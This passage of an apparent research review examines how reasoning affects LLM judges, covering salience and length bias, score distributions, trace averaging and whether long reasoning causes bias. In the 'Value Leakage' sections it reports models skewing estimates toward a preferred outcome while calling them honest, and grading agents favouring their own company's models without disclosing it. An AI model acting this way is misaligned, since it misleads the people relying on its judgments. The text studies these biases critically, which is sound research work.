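Two other versions of the message are a better test of overweighting. In one, the analyst uses impressive jargon about a method that doesn't suit the problem. This had almost no more influence than the plain figure, with thinking on or off. In the other, the method is plausible but the statistics are impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers, when the true interval would be about 73.3% to 76.7%. Such numbers should add nothing to the analyst's credibility, yet they added about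 74% as much influence as valid statistics did. In both modes, each of the four models' SPIs for impossible and valid statistics were within 0.03 of each other.

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the narrow interval as a mistake at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, the Claude models questioned the interval in only 15–29% of their chains of thought, and in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases they endorsed the analyst anyway. In one case, Sonnet called the interval suspicious but still decided to give the analyst's figure significant weight.

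Prompts that asked for checks had mixed success. A checklist naming the relevant errors reduced Opus's SPI by 0.39 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.18 for valid ones, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket skepticism. That description fits OpenAI's GPT-5.4 less well, since its SPI fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. The checklist is still an unrealistic remedy, because its writer has to know in advance what will be wrong.

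### Judging summaries and translations

Sometimes a judge is supposed to assess surface quality itself. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) had models rate news summaries on four qualities and compared the ratings with human ones. The table shows the rank correlations for the two DeepSeek models.

| Quality of the summary | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
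| Consistency with the article's facts | 0.331 | 0.565 |
| Coherence | 0.462 | 0.381 |
| Relevance | 0.446 | 0.303 |
| Fluency | 0.356 | 0.157 |

R1 was much better at judging factual consistency, the one quality that a judge can check line by line against the article, and worse at judging the other three. A Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning showed the same pattern, but a similarly trained Llama 70B model got worse on factual consistency too. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also did worse than GPT-4o-mini on factual consistency, but better on coherence and fluency. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily help, even when a judge can check the answer.

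Larionov and colleagues also compared effort levels within a single model, o3-mini. For translations from English to German, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.577 at high effort. For summaries, the average correlation barely changed, from 0.335 to 0.337. Extra reasoning has a clear use in the translation task, because the prompt asks the model to find errors and rate how serious each one is, while the summary prompt asks for a score on a general quality.

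R1's lower correlations could mean that it overweighted something, but they could also come from random error or from a narrower spread of scores.

### Reading another model's reasoning

A judge's own reasoning is different from reasoning that it reads. If the model under evaluation shows its chain of thought, the judge has to assess that text too, and the text's fluency or length can act as a surface feature. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with judges that gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own.

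The judges decided whether answers by Qwen3-8B were correct. On a set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The table shows how often three of the judges accepted wrong and correct answers, calculated from the published error rates, along with their sensitivity (d′).

| Judge and what it saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 50% | 84% | 1.02 |
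| Qwen3-8B, answer and reasoning | 86% | 96% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answer only | 45% | 91% | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answer and reasoning | 23% | 75% | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer only | 29% | 91% | 1.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer and reasoning | 8% | 56% | 1.59 |

The weak judge became far more lenient and less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as more selective because their overall accuracy improved on these questions. But both became stricter, which raises accuracy when three-quarters of the answers are wrong, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude began to reject almost half of the correct answers. Chen and colleagues saw a similar shift when their judges read more detailed accounts of how restaurant recommendations had been checked.

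Strong judges could be too lenient as well. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3-8B, every judge accepted more answers after reading it.

In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The statements made the text less coherent but did not change the relevant argument or the final answer. When they came at the beginning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in this test were correct. When they came at the end, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39.2%. Replacing all four with false statements did not consistently make the judges harsher.

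The judges clearly gave the coherence of the reasoning too much weight, since they rejected correct answers. Thinking before the verdict might have increased or reduced that weight.

### Why the studies disagree

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear in three of these studies, so we can compare tasks while holding the models roughly constant. R1 did better than V3 at following instructions, answering factual questions under pressure from a false authority, and checking a summary against an article. It did worse at resisting length and concreteness, and at rating fluency and relevance. In the tasks where R1 did better, the judge could usually check the answers against a fact, a source text or an explicit instruction.

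The majority claims are an exception, because R1 resisted them better than V3 even on preference data, where there is often no fact to check. But a statement that 90% of people favor an answer is easy to separate from the answer, so a judge that recognizes it as irrelevant can ignore it. Length is harder to ignore, because a longer answer often does contain more useful information. A judge that reasons about completeness and detail, which are legitimate criteria, can end up rewarding length as a side effect.

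The impossible statistics show that a feature also has to prompt the judge to check it. The Claude models knew enough to reject the narrow confidence interval, and thinking gave them room to do so, but they were asked to estimate a number, not to review the analyst's statistics, and they seldom checked the interval on their own.

The effect of model ability is less simple. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had plenty of room to improve with thinking, since it was right on only 60% of the Chat Hard pairs without it. V3 already chose correctly on 15 of the 17 pairs that tested length, so a reasoning counterpart could gain at most two pairs and could lose many more. The 0.6-billion-parameter model, at the low end of ability, gained almost nothing from thinking on difficult pairs.

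The quality gap between the answers also matters. *Justice or Prejudice?* found judges more vulnerable to bias on preference data, where the answers tend to be closer in quality, because a small bias is then enough to change the verdict. This may partly explain why majority claims harmed preference judgments much more than factual ones in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

The conflicting findings on length are the hardest to resolve. Thinking made the small Qwen model less susceptible to answer length, while R1 and QwQ were more susceptible than their non-reasoning counterparts. The Qwen experiment compared the same model with thinking on and off, but only on verifiable answers. The comparison by Huang and colleagues used separately trained models and 17 pairs. To settle this, researchers would have to turn thinking on and off in one large model and vary the length of answers to open-ended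 questions, where the judge can't work out which answer is right.

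## How reasoning narrows the spread of scores

Most experiments on LLM judges record one verdict per case. But a language model computes a probability for every score it could give, so researchers can also see how close a judge came to giving a different score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that a chain of thought concentrates these probabilities on fewer scores, and that judges often did better without a chain of thought. A narrow spread doesn't imply that a judge weighs the considerations wrongly, for example by fixing on one and dropping the others.

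### Most likely score and mean score

When a judge is about to write a score from 1 to 9, researchers can read off the probability of each digit, just as Chegini and colleagues did with the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". Researchers usually take the most likely score (the mode), but they can instead take the mean by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a judge gives two answers these probabilities:

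| | Score 4 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 7 | 7.4 |
| Answer B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 7 | 5.8 |

The answers tie on their most likely score, but the mean shows that the judge had serious doubts about B and none about A. *TrustJudge* (2025) formalizes this by constructing pairs of distributions with the same most likely score but different means.

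Whether the most likely score or the mean is better depends on how much a near miss matters. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) explain in *TRACT* that the most likely score is best if only exact hits count, while the mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution usually works better than taking a single score from it.

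### The effect of a chain of thought

When a judge reasons first, researchers read the probabilities after the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues found that a chain of thought reduced the spread of scores for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B in every setting they tabulated. When GPT-4o scored single answers, the spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning similarly pushed safety classifiers' scores toward the extremes.

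If a judge is 98% sure of a 7 for both answer A and answer B after reasoning, the two mean scores are almost the same and no longer help to rank the answers. This may be why judges without a chain of thought did better in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons when Wang and colleagues used the mean. Skipping the chain of thought did not have the same advantage in pairwise ranking, where the judge compares two answers directly instead of scoring them. A direct comparison probably depends less on fine differences between scores.

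Wang and colleagues used one prompt design and ordinary chat models from 2024, prompted to reason. They generated only one chain of thought for each case, picking the most likely token at every step. Their figures therefore show how settled the score was after that chain of thought, but not how much it would have changed with a different one.

### Why narrowing is not overweighting

A judge that reads the same answer twice may write two different chains of thought, or traces. Its average score over all the traces it could write is

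average score = Σ (probability of trace × score after that trace)

Suppose that 70% of a judge's reasoning traces focus on a flaw in the answer and end with a score of 3, while 30% focus on a strength and end with an 8. The average score is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5. Without reasoning, the same judge might assign 70% probability to a 3 and 30% to an 8, which gives the same average. Reasoning has reduced the spread of scores after any single trace to zero without changing the average.

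The uncertainty has moved to the choice of trace. In general, the variance of a judge's scores has two parts:

total variance = average variance within traces + variance between traces

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.7 × (3 − 4.5)² + 0.3 × (8 − 4.5)² = 5.25, which gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues measured only the first part.

However, most people who use a judge run it once. If they always use its most likely trace, the score in this example is always 3, which is 1.5 points too low if 4.5 is correct, and the strength has no influence. If they draw one trace at random, the score is right on average, but any single score is off by either 1.5 or 3.5 points. Using the most likely trace overweights whichever consideration comes up most often, whether or not it is alarming. If 70% of the traces had dwelt on the strength, the score would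 have been 8, which is too generous.

### When the average itself moves

Reasoning causes overweighting if it makes traces about the flaw more common than the evidence warrants. In the table, the scores stay at 3 and 8, and only the number of traces that focus on the flaw changes.

| Traces about the flaw | Average score | Score after the most likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.75 | 8 |
| 55% | 5.25 | 3 |
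| 70% | 4.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 3 |

If the evidence warrants a score of 3 in 70% of traces and reasoning raises that share to 90%, the average score falls by a full point. The score after the most likely trace stays at 3, so an experimenter who ran only that trace would miss the change. If the share instead rises from 45% to 55%, the same experimenter would overestimate the change, because the average falls by half a point while the score after the most likely trace drops from 8 to 3.

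Using only the most likely trace can hide amplification. Suppose vivid wording raises the share of traces about the flaw from 70% to 75% when reasoning is short, and from 70% to 90% when it is long. The average gap between the vivid and plain versions grows from 0.25 points to 1 point, so longer reasoning has increased the effect of vividness by 0.75 points. But the most likely trace is about the flaw in all four cases, so all four scores are 3 and the measured amplification is zero.

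The average can also change because the traces about the flaw end in lower scores. If they end in a 2 instead of a 3 but still make up 70% of the traces, the average is 3.8. To tell these changes apart, researchers would have to sample many traces for each version of a case and sort them by their main topic.

### Averaging over several traces

One remedy is to sample several traces and average their scores. With ten traces in the 70/30 example, the standard error is 2.3 / √10, or about 0.7 points. A majority vote returns the most common verdict instead of the average. The majority score is 3 about 78% of the time with three traces and about 92% with eleven, so adding votes makes the result more stable but moves it further from 4.5.

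Wang and colleagues did not test averaging over many chains of thought, but others have since tried similar methods, some with reasoning models. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had each judge assess three times whether summaries agreed with their source articles. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own criteria and a critique before scoring. They then added up its scores over many samples, which ranks answers the same way averaging would. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) had models grade 900 conversations in which students explained their answers to math problems. Frohn reports agreement with human graders beyond chance, where 1 is perfect.

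| Judge | One run | Several runs combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.8% | 72.3% (majority of 3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% (majority of 3) |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9% | 71.0% (sum of 32) |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.701 | 0.714 (majority of 7) |

Extra votes bring small gains. DeepSeek-GRM improved by 1.1 percentage points with 32 times as many samples. Frohn found no significant benefit from extra votes in any of four models, because each model already gave the same answer almost every time. But Frohn tested repeated votes only with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, where the reasoning could vary little from one vote to the next.

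It is unclear how much reasoning models vary between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations it compared. Its agreement with itself was 0.563, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports agreement of 0.93 to 0.98 on the same benchmark for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also 0.992 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Differences between the two experiments, such as how randomly the models sampled their words, may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. If a judge nearly always repeats its verdict, averaging over several runs adds little.

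Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the most thorough test on reasoning models. Their judges compared two answers and could declare a tie. Since a finished trace nearly settles the verdict, they ignored the probabilities after each trace and counted verdicts over many traces. To measure the strength of a preference, they used

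s = ½ ln((votes for the first + 1) / (votes for the second + 1))

A 5–4 split gives s = 0.09 and a 9–0 split gives s = 1.15, though a majority vote would treat them alike. The method combines s with the number of tie votes and learns from a small set of labeled examples when to declare a tie. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 4 and 12 traces per comparison.

| Task | Majority vote, 4 | Majority vote, 12 | Calibrated counts, 4 | Calibrated counts, 12 |
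|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Math | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

Extra traces improved the calibrated method on every task but improved majority voting only on translation. The results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B were similar. Some of the calibrated method's advantage comes from the labels, which correct a judge that declares too many or too few ties. This correction is valuable because Gemini's share of ties ranged from 12.4% to 37.6% across three slightly different prompts.

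### What averaging can't fix

None of these experiments varied how salient a consideration was, so they show that combining traces can reduce noise, not that it reduces overweighting. If reasoning has raised the share of traces about the flaw to 90%, the average of a thousand traces will be very close to 3.5. A judge can also repeat its mistakes. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when it saw the same pair again, but changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

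Dadkhahi and colleagues addressed the effect of answer order by showing the answers in each order for half of the traces. A similar approach might work for salience if an operator wrote several versions of a case, some vivid and some plain, and averaged the scores. This would reduce the influence of any one wording, but not of a consideration that stands out in every version.

It is also hard to know what share of a model's traces should favor each answer, given the evidence. One possible standard is how people divide on the same case. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had models predict how people would split over whether a post was hateful, what emotion it expressed, or which chatbot answer was more helpful. Asking the model what proportion of people would choose each label predicted the split better than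 sampling ten answers and counting them, although sampling was better at predicting the majority's label. The variation between a model's traces is therefore a poor guide to how much reasonable people disagree.

Reasoning models also did worse when people were closely divided. On those items, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family beat chat models built on the same base models in only 18% of comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped them. Yet a chain of thought improved the chat models' predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning doesn't always make models worse at predicting disagreement. Ni and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models did worse because they were trained on problems with one correct answer. In 40 cases they read where R1 and V3 disagreed, the reasoning model's responses usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the labeling guidelines in the same way,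 while the chat model's responses took people's different backgrounds into account.

### Scoring without reasoning

The other remedy is to skip the reasoning and take the mean of the direct scores. This takes little compute, and Wang and colleagues found that it also reduced extreme cases of position bias. But in later tests, judges mostly did better with reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that small Qwen 3 judges were about 10 percentage points less accurate with thinking off, even when the researchers combined several of their verdicts.

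*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On difficult comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B lost the most consistency, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or even improved. A strong model may be able to weigh an answer without writing out an explanation.

Frohn's results for GPT-5.4 don't fit that pattern. The full model's agreement with human graders rose from 0.701 without reasoning to 0.760 at low effort, then stayed about the same at higher levels. GPT-5.4 Mini's agreement fell from 0.756 without reasoning to 0.705 at low effort, then rose to 0.763 at high effort. The drop could be due to chance, since no difference between neighboring effort levels was significant after correction. Both models also wrote fewer than 200 reasoning tokens on average,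 even at high effort, and Frohn used single verdicts instead of means.

Training can remove the conflict between reasoning and using the mean score. Chiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to make its mean score match reference scores. On four test sets, the average correlation with the reference scores was 0.623 without a chain of thought and 0.650 with one. The chain-of-thought version did better only after a second round of training on reasoning the model had written itself. When trained only on GPT-4's reasoning, its correlation was 0.094 lower, worse than the version without a chain of thought.

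## Whether long reasoning causes bias or bias lengthens reasoning

Reasoning models mostly set the length of their own reasoning, so a researcher can sort their answers by reasoning length and check whether those with longer reasoning are more biased. But a correlation would not show that the extra reasoning caused the bias. A hard question could cause both, or a model could keep reasoning because it has reached an answer that conflicts with its first guess or preferences. Experiments have shown that a wrong first guess lengthens reasoning, and that preferences can make longer reasoning look less biased than it is.

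### Position bias in longer traces

Xiao Wang's *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) makes the most direct case that position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list, grows with reasoning length. The paper's position bias score is higher the more a model favors a particular slot regardless of its content. For example, if the right answer to a question is moved from A to B, C and D in turn, a model that picks the right answer each time has no position bias, and one that picks C all four times is as biased as possible.

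In twelve of thirteen configurations, the score correlated positively with reasoning length after the analysis controlled for another variable, with partial correlations between 0.11 and 0.41. Squaring these figures shows that length could account for 1% to 17% of the remaining variation in the score.

Question difficulty alone could produce this correlation. Models tend to write more about harder questions, and position is more likely to affect a choice when the options seem about equally good. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern when models chose between investments. Moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, but this affected the model's choices only when the options were nearly tied.

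Suppose putting the right answer in a good position adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the model chooses it, and putting it in a bad position subtracts 0.5. On an easy question, where the log-odds would otherwise be 3, the model is right 97% of the time with the answer in the good position and 92% with it in the bad one. On a hard question, where the log-odds would otherwise be 0.3, it is right 69% and 45% of the time. The measured bias is about five times as large on the hard question, even though position has the same effect on the log-odds in both.

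Controlling for accuracy would remove only part of this problem. A model that gets two questions right, one easily and one by a narrow margin, will probably write more about the second.

Wang also cut the reasoning at different points and let the model continue from there. For one model, the share of continuations that shifted toward its preferred position rose from 16% at early points to 32% at late ones. This is better evidence because it examines what happens after a given amount of reasoning. But only long traces have late points, so the late cuts may come mostly from harder questions. Suppose that continuations shift 10% of the time on easy questions and 35% on hard ones, wherever the cut falls. If three-quarters of the early cuts but only an eighth of the late ones come from easy questions, the average rises from 16% to 32% even though length has no effect. To rule this out, a researcher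 would have to cut the same set of traces at every point.

Other results on position bias fit the idea that close decisions matter. Wang and colleagues, whose judges tended to favor the last answer, found that reasoning models were much less affected by changes in answer order on factual questions than on preference data, where the answers are often close in quality. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models' performance depended less than other models' on where the relevant document appeared in the prompt. Because this result compares different models, it doesn't contradict a correlation within each model, but it is evidence against a general rule that more thinking means more position bias.

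### How a first guess prolongs reasoning

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, studied whether bias lengthens reasoning. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 guessed that the letter "r" appears twice in "strawberry". When it reasoned, it counted three, then wrote that it might be making a mistake and started checking again.

To measure such guesses, they made a model answer immediately, without reasoning, 64 times per question. They then calculated the average distance between these guesses and the answer the model gave after reasoning. If 48 guesses are 2, 16 are 3 and the final answer is 3, the average distance is 48/64 = 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, they used the share of guesses that differed from the final answer.

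The table compares the half of the questions with the closest guesses to the half with the most distant ones. It gives average output lengths in tokens for a letter-counting task in Chinese and for the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | Counting, close guesses | Counting, distant guesses | AIME, close guesses | AIME, distant guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 557 | 736 | 7,935 | 9,764 |
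| QwQ-32B | 716 | 866 | 10,240 | 13,522 |
| Qwen 14B trained on R1's reasoning | 944 | 1,229 | 8,882 | 12,710 |

Outputs were 21% to 43% longer when the guess was distant. Dang and colleagues argue that difficulty was not the reason, because models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether the guess was close or distant. The difference arose afterward, when the models kept rechecking. But some questions may be hard in a way that only shows up during checking, so Dang and colleagues also ran two interventions on the Qwen model.

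In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer, then let it continue. They measured how much of the later reasoning disappeared:

r = (original length − length without the question) / (original length − length at first answer)

For the 2024 AIME, the reduction is (10,796 − 7,706) / (10,796 − 5,023) = 53.5%. Across five sets of questions, it ranged from 31% to 53.5%. Accuracy hardly changed on letter counting and rose slightly on the harder tasks, so most of the deleted reasoning was unnecessary.

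Deleting the question weakens the first guess, but it also keeps the model from checking whether it misread something. Still, the deletion shortened the reasoning most where the guess had been distant. On the AIME, the difference in reasoning length between distant and close guesses fell from 43% to 12.5%.

The other intervention changed the guesses themselves. Dang and colleagues selected 500 counting questions with close guesses and 500 with distant ones. They trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement about each answer. The statements were false for the questions with close guesses and true for the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on similar statements about unrelated questions.

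| Questions and training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Close guesses, false statements about other questions | 356 | 89.5% |
| Close guesses, false statements about these questions | 455 | 83.4% |
| Distant guesses, true statements about other questions | 601 | 67.0% |
| Distant guesses, true statements about these questions | 412 | 76.6% |

False statements made the reasoning 28% longer, and true ones made it 31% shorter. Each comparison used the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. The training may have changed the model's knowledge as well as its first guess, but either way the cause came before the reasoning.

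Planting a wrong guess also made the model less accurate. Because the guess caused both the longer reasoning and the errors, a correlation between the two would not show that long reasoning caused the mistakes. Shortening the reasoning may not help either. One training method cut the average length on the counting task by slightly more than half, but questions with distant guesses still produced outputs 27% longer than the others.

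Dang and colleagues tested only questions with definite answers. If the same thing happens in LLM judges, a judge that initially favored an answer for its length or polish would reason longest when its criteria favored the other answer, because it would be counteracting the influence of a surface feature.

### Revising until the answer is acceptable

Preferences can prolong reasoning too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet with a friend, under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Another version swapped the causes.

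The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt didn't mention a bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on each side half the time. Using both versions also cancels out anchoring, because the threshold pulls estimates the same way whichever side is good. If p is the share of estimates that lead to the good donation, the bias is

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates fell on the good side. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, so 58% of its estimates did.

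In one trace, Claude Opus 4.6 had to answer below 40 million spots to cause the good donation. It called the bet an attempt to manipulate its answer and resolved to ignore it. It then estimated 54 million, 52.6 million and 48 million, and described the 48 million as "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It found a reason to revise an assumption after each estimate, moved to 41 million, and then answered 36 million.

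A model could produce a large bias this way even if none of its individual estimates were biased, because the bias would come entirely from its rule for when to stop. Suppose it makes up to three estimates, each with an even chance of landing on either side, and stops as soon as one lands on the good side. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, which gives a bias of 0.75.

The same rule has a misleading effect on the relationship between length and bias:

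| Estimates made | Share of traces | Final estimate on the good side | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Two | 25% | 100% | 1 |
| Three | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| All traces | 100% | 87.5% | 0.75 |

In this example, longer traces are less biased, and the longest look unbiased because they include all the cases in which the model failed to reach the good side. Yet extra reasoning causes all of the bias, since the model's overall bias would be zero if it could make only one estimate.

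Betley and colleagues found this correlation in most of the models they tested, with exceptions such as the Qwen models. In Claude Opus 4.7, it held for eight of the nine quantities. The researchers warn against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias, because most models wrote more, and made more separate estimates, when their first estimate fell on the bad side. With Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort, 48% of the traces that started on the bad side ended on the good side, while only 8% of those that started on the good side ended on the bad side. Some of this difference may be because first estimates on the good side were often far from the threshold.

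The bias grew between the first and last estimates in every model, but not always because the model moved its estimates toward the good side. In Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the median estimates for the two versions of the bet grew from 8% to 24% of the threshold during the reasoning. In several other models, the gap stayed about the same or shrank. Betley and colleagues explain that the early estimates were more scattered, and that as they converged, the same gap put more of them on the good side.

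### What changing the effort showed

Raising the effort setting avoids the selection problem, because the researcher chooses the setting before the model makes its first estimate. Higher effort reduced the bias, most clearly in the Claude models. If extra effort only gave a model more attempts under the stopping rule, the bias would have risen, from 0.75 with three attempts to 0.94 with five. So higher effort must also do something else, such as helping the model calculate more carefully or ignore the bet. The experiment shows the effect of the whole setting, which may differ from the effect of length alone.

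In another of their tasks, models had to pick one of two leisure activities at random for a group of friends. Again, the bias toward activities they had rated highly was smaller at higher effort. But GPT-5.5 remained strongly biased even at very high effort. Across 100 activities, the correlation between its ratings and how often it picked each one was 0.82. A clock that showed microseconds reduced this only to 0.53, because the model often read the time first and then decided which digits would favor which activity. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14, probably because heads conventionally means the first option. An AI judge could bias its verdict in a similar way by settling its criteria after seeing which verdict they lead to.

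A follow-up project on LessWrong, *counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour*, tested at what point in the reasoning the bet influences the answer. The researcher took 250 of Qwen3.5's traces from the donation task, cut each at several points, and had the model continue from each cut 25 times under each of three prompts. One prompt kept the original bet, one swapped the causes, and one omitted the bet.

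Swapping the causes had an effect of 0.62 on the bias scale at the start of the reasoning, but only 0.26 a fifth of the way through. By then, the text already written was enough to produce 88% of the original bias even when the prompt no longer mentioned the bet. Most of these partial traces did not yet contain an estimate. In a question about crochet stitches, for example, the model had only begun to choose the size of a shawl and the number of stitches per centimeter.

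Qwen3.5's bias therefore seems to have come from its early assumptions, not from rejecting finished estimates. Most of the bias would remain if the model reasoned for much less time. The first cut was a fifth of the way through the reasoning, so the shift may have happened even earlier. A smaller test of Qwen3.6 gave a similar result, with 74% of the bias in the text by that point. But nobody has repeated the test on the Claude models, whose repeated revisions look more like the stopping rule.

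### Grading answers with model names attached

Betley and colleagues also tested whether preferences affect grading. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.4, files of questions with four answers each, and asked the agents to pick the best answer to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the researchers randomly attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An unbiased grader would choose each name 25% of the time.

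Both agents favored answers labeled with the names of more capable models and, less strongly, those labeled with their own company's models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labeled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex preferred the GPT-4o label on general questions but treated the two labels equally on proofs. Neither agent told the user that the names had influenced its choices.

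A grader that can't decide between two answers might reasonably use the author's reputation as evidence. That would explain the preference for capable models, but it would not easily explain why each agent favored its own company.

Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both, so hiding the names was more reliable than leaving the agent to decide what was relevant. This experiment did not vary the amount of reasoning, so we don't know whether longer reasoning would have increased or reduced the names' influence.

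### Separating overthinking from length

Two traces of the same length can contain very different reasoning, such as working through ten relevant facts or switching between the same two answers ten times. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from overthinking, which they define as excessive doubt or complexity, such as returning to the same options more than three times.

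The study used a benchmark of questions about social groups. For some questions, the right choice is "unknown" because they don't contain enough information to answer. In the main analysis, two Qwen3 models produced about 125,000 reasoning traces, and DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled the behaviors in each one. An answer counted as biased only if it was wrong and in line with a stereotype, which happened in 0.72% of cases.

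Ramineni and colleagues then estimated how each behavior was related to the odds of a biased answer. Overthinking was the strongest predictor. Before any adjustment for length, its coefficient was about 2.06, which means the odds of a biased answer were about 7.8 times as high when overthinking was present (an odds ratio of e^2.06).

Traces with overthinking averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest, so length could explain some of the link between overthinking and biased answers. When Ramineni and colleagues added length to the analysis, the odds ratio for overthinking fell to 2.47 (p = .018), which would raise a 0.72% chance of a biased answer to about 1.8%. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of length was associated with 4.09 times the odds of a biased answer. If they used natural logarithms, doubling the length would multiply the odds by about 2.7.

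These results suggest that going back and forth predicts bias beyond what length predicts, but they don't show that length is harmless. They also depend on the prompt. When the prompt told the models to beware of bias and rely only on the given facts, the odds ratio for overthinking was about nine times as large as without the warning, even after adjusting for length. But the warning also strongly reduced the odds of a biased answer, so the higher ratio applies to a much smaller risk.

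The main limit is that overthinking was observed rather than assigned experimentally. A model may go back and forth because it is already drawn to the stereotyped answer and its reasoning keeps contradicting that answer, just as a wrong guess prolonged the counting in the experiments by Dang and colleagues. DeepSeek's overthinking labels were also imperfect, and their chance-corrected agreement with human labels was 0.64. Because length and overthinking are closely related, errors in these labels could make some of the apparent effect of overthinking look like an effect of length.

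Ramineni and colleagues did change the effort setting for another model, gpt-oss-120b. It gave fewer biased answers at medium effort than at low effort, and they found no overthinking at either level. But it averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 86 at medium, so the comparison is between brief reasoning and almost none.

Other research on social bias also finds that length predicts little. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), longer traces were less often correct on three benchmarks, but the correlations were weak (−0.15 to −0.23), so length accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in correctness.

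*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) suggests why longer reasoning can either reduce or increase bias. It follows a model's predictions for the two versions of a counterfactual pair as the reasoning deepens. Each prediction becomes more confident in whichever direction it is already moving. Thinking removes a bias if both predictions move toward the same answer and creates one if they move apart. However, the researchers grouped the pairs by whether the final answers agreed, so pairs that ended in disagreement were bound to show a growing gap. The average gap over all pairs would better measure whether thinking increases bias overall.

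### Designs that can identify an effect of length

Researchers can measure the effect of a reasoning setting by assigning it at random and comparing all the answers under each setting, whatever their length. For an LLM judge, they also need to run both versions of a counterfactual pair under each setting. Sorting the answers by length afterward would bring back the selection problem.

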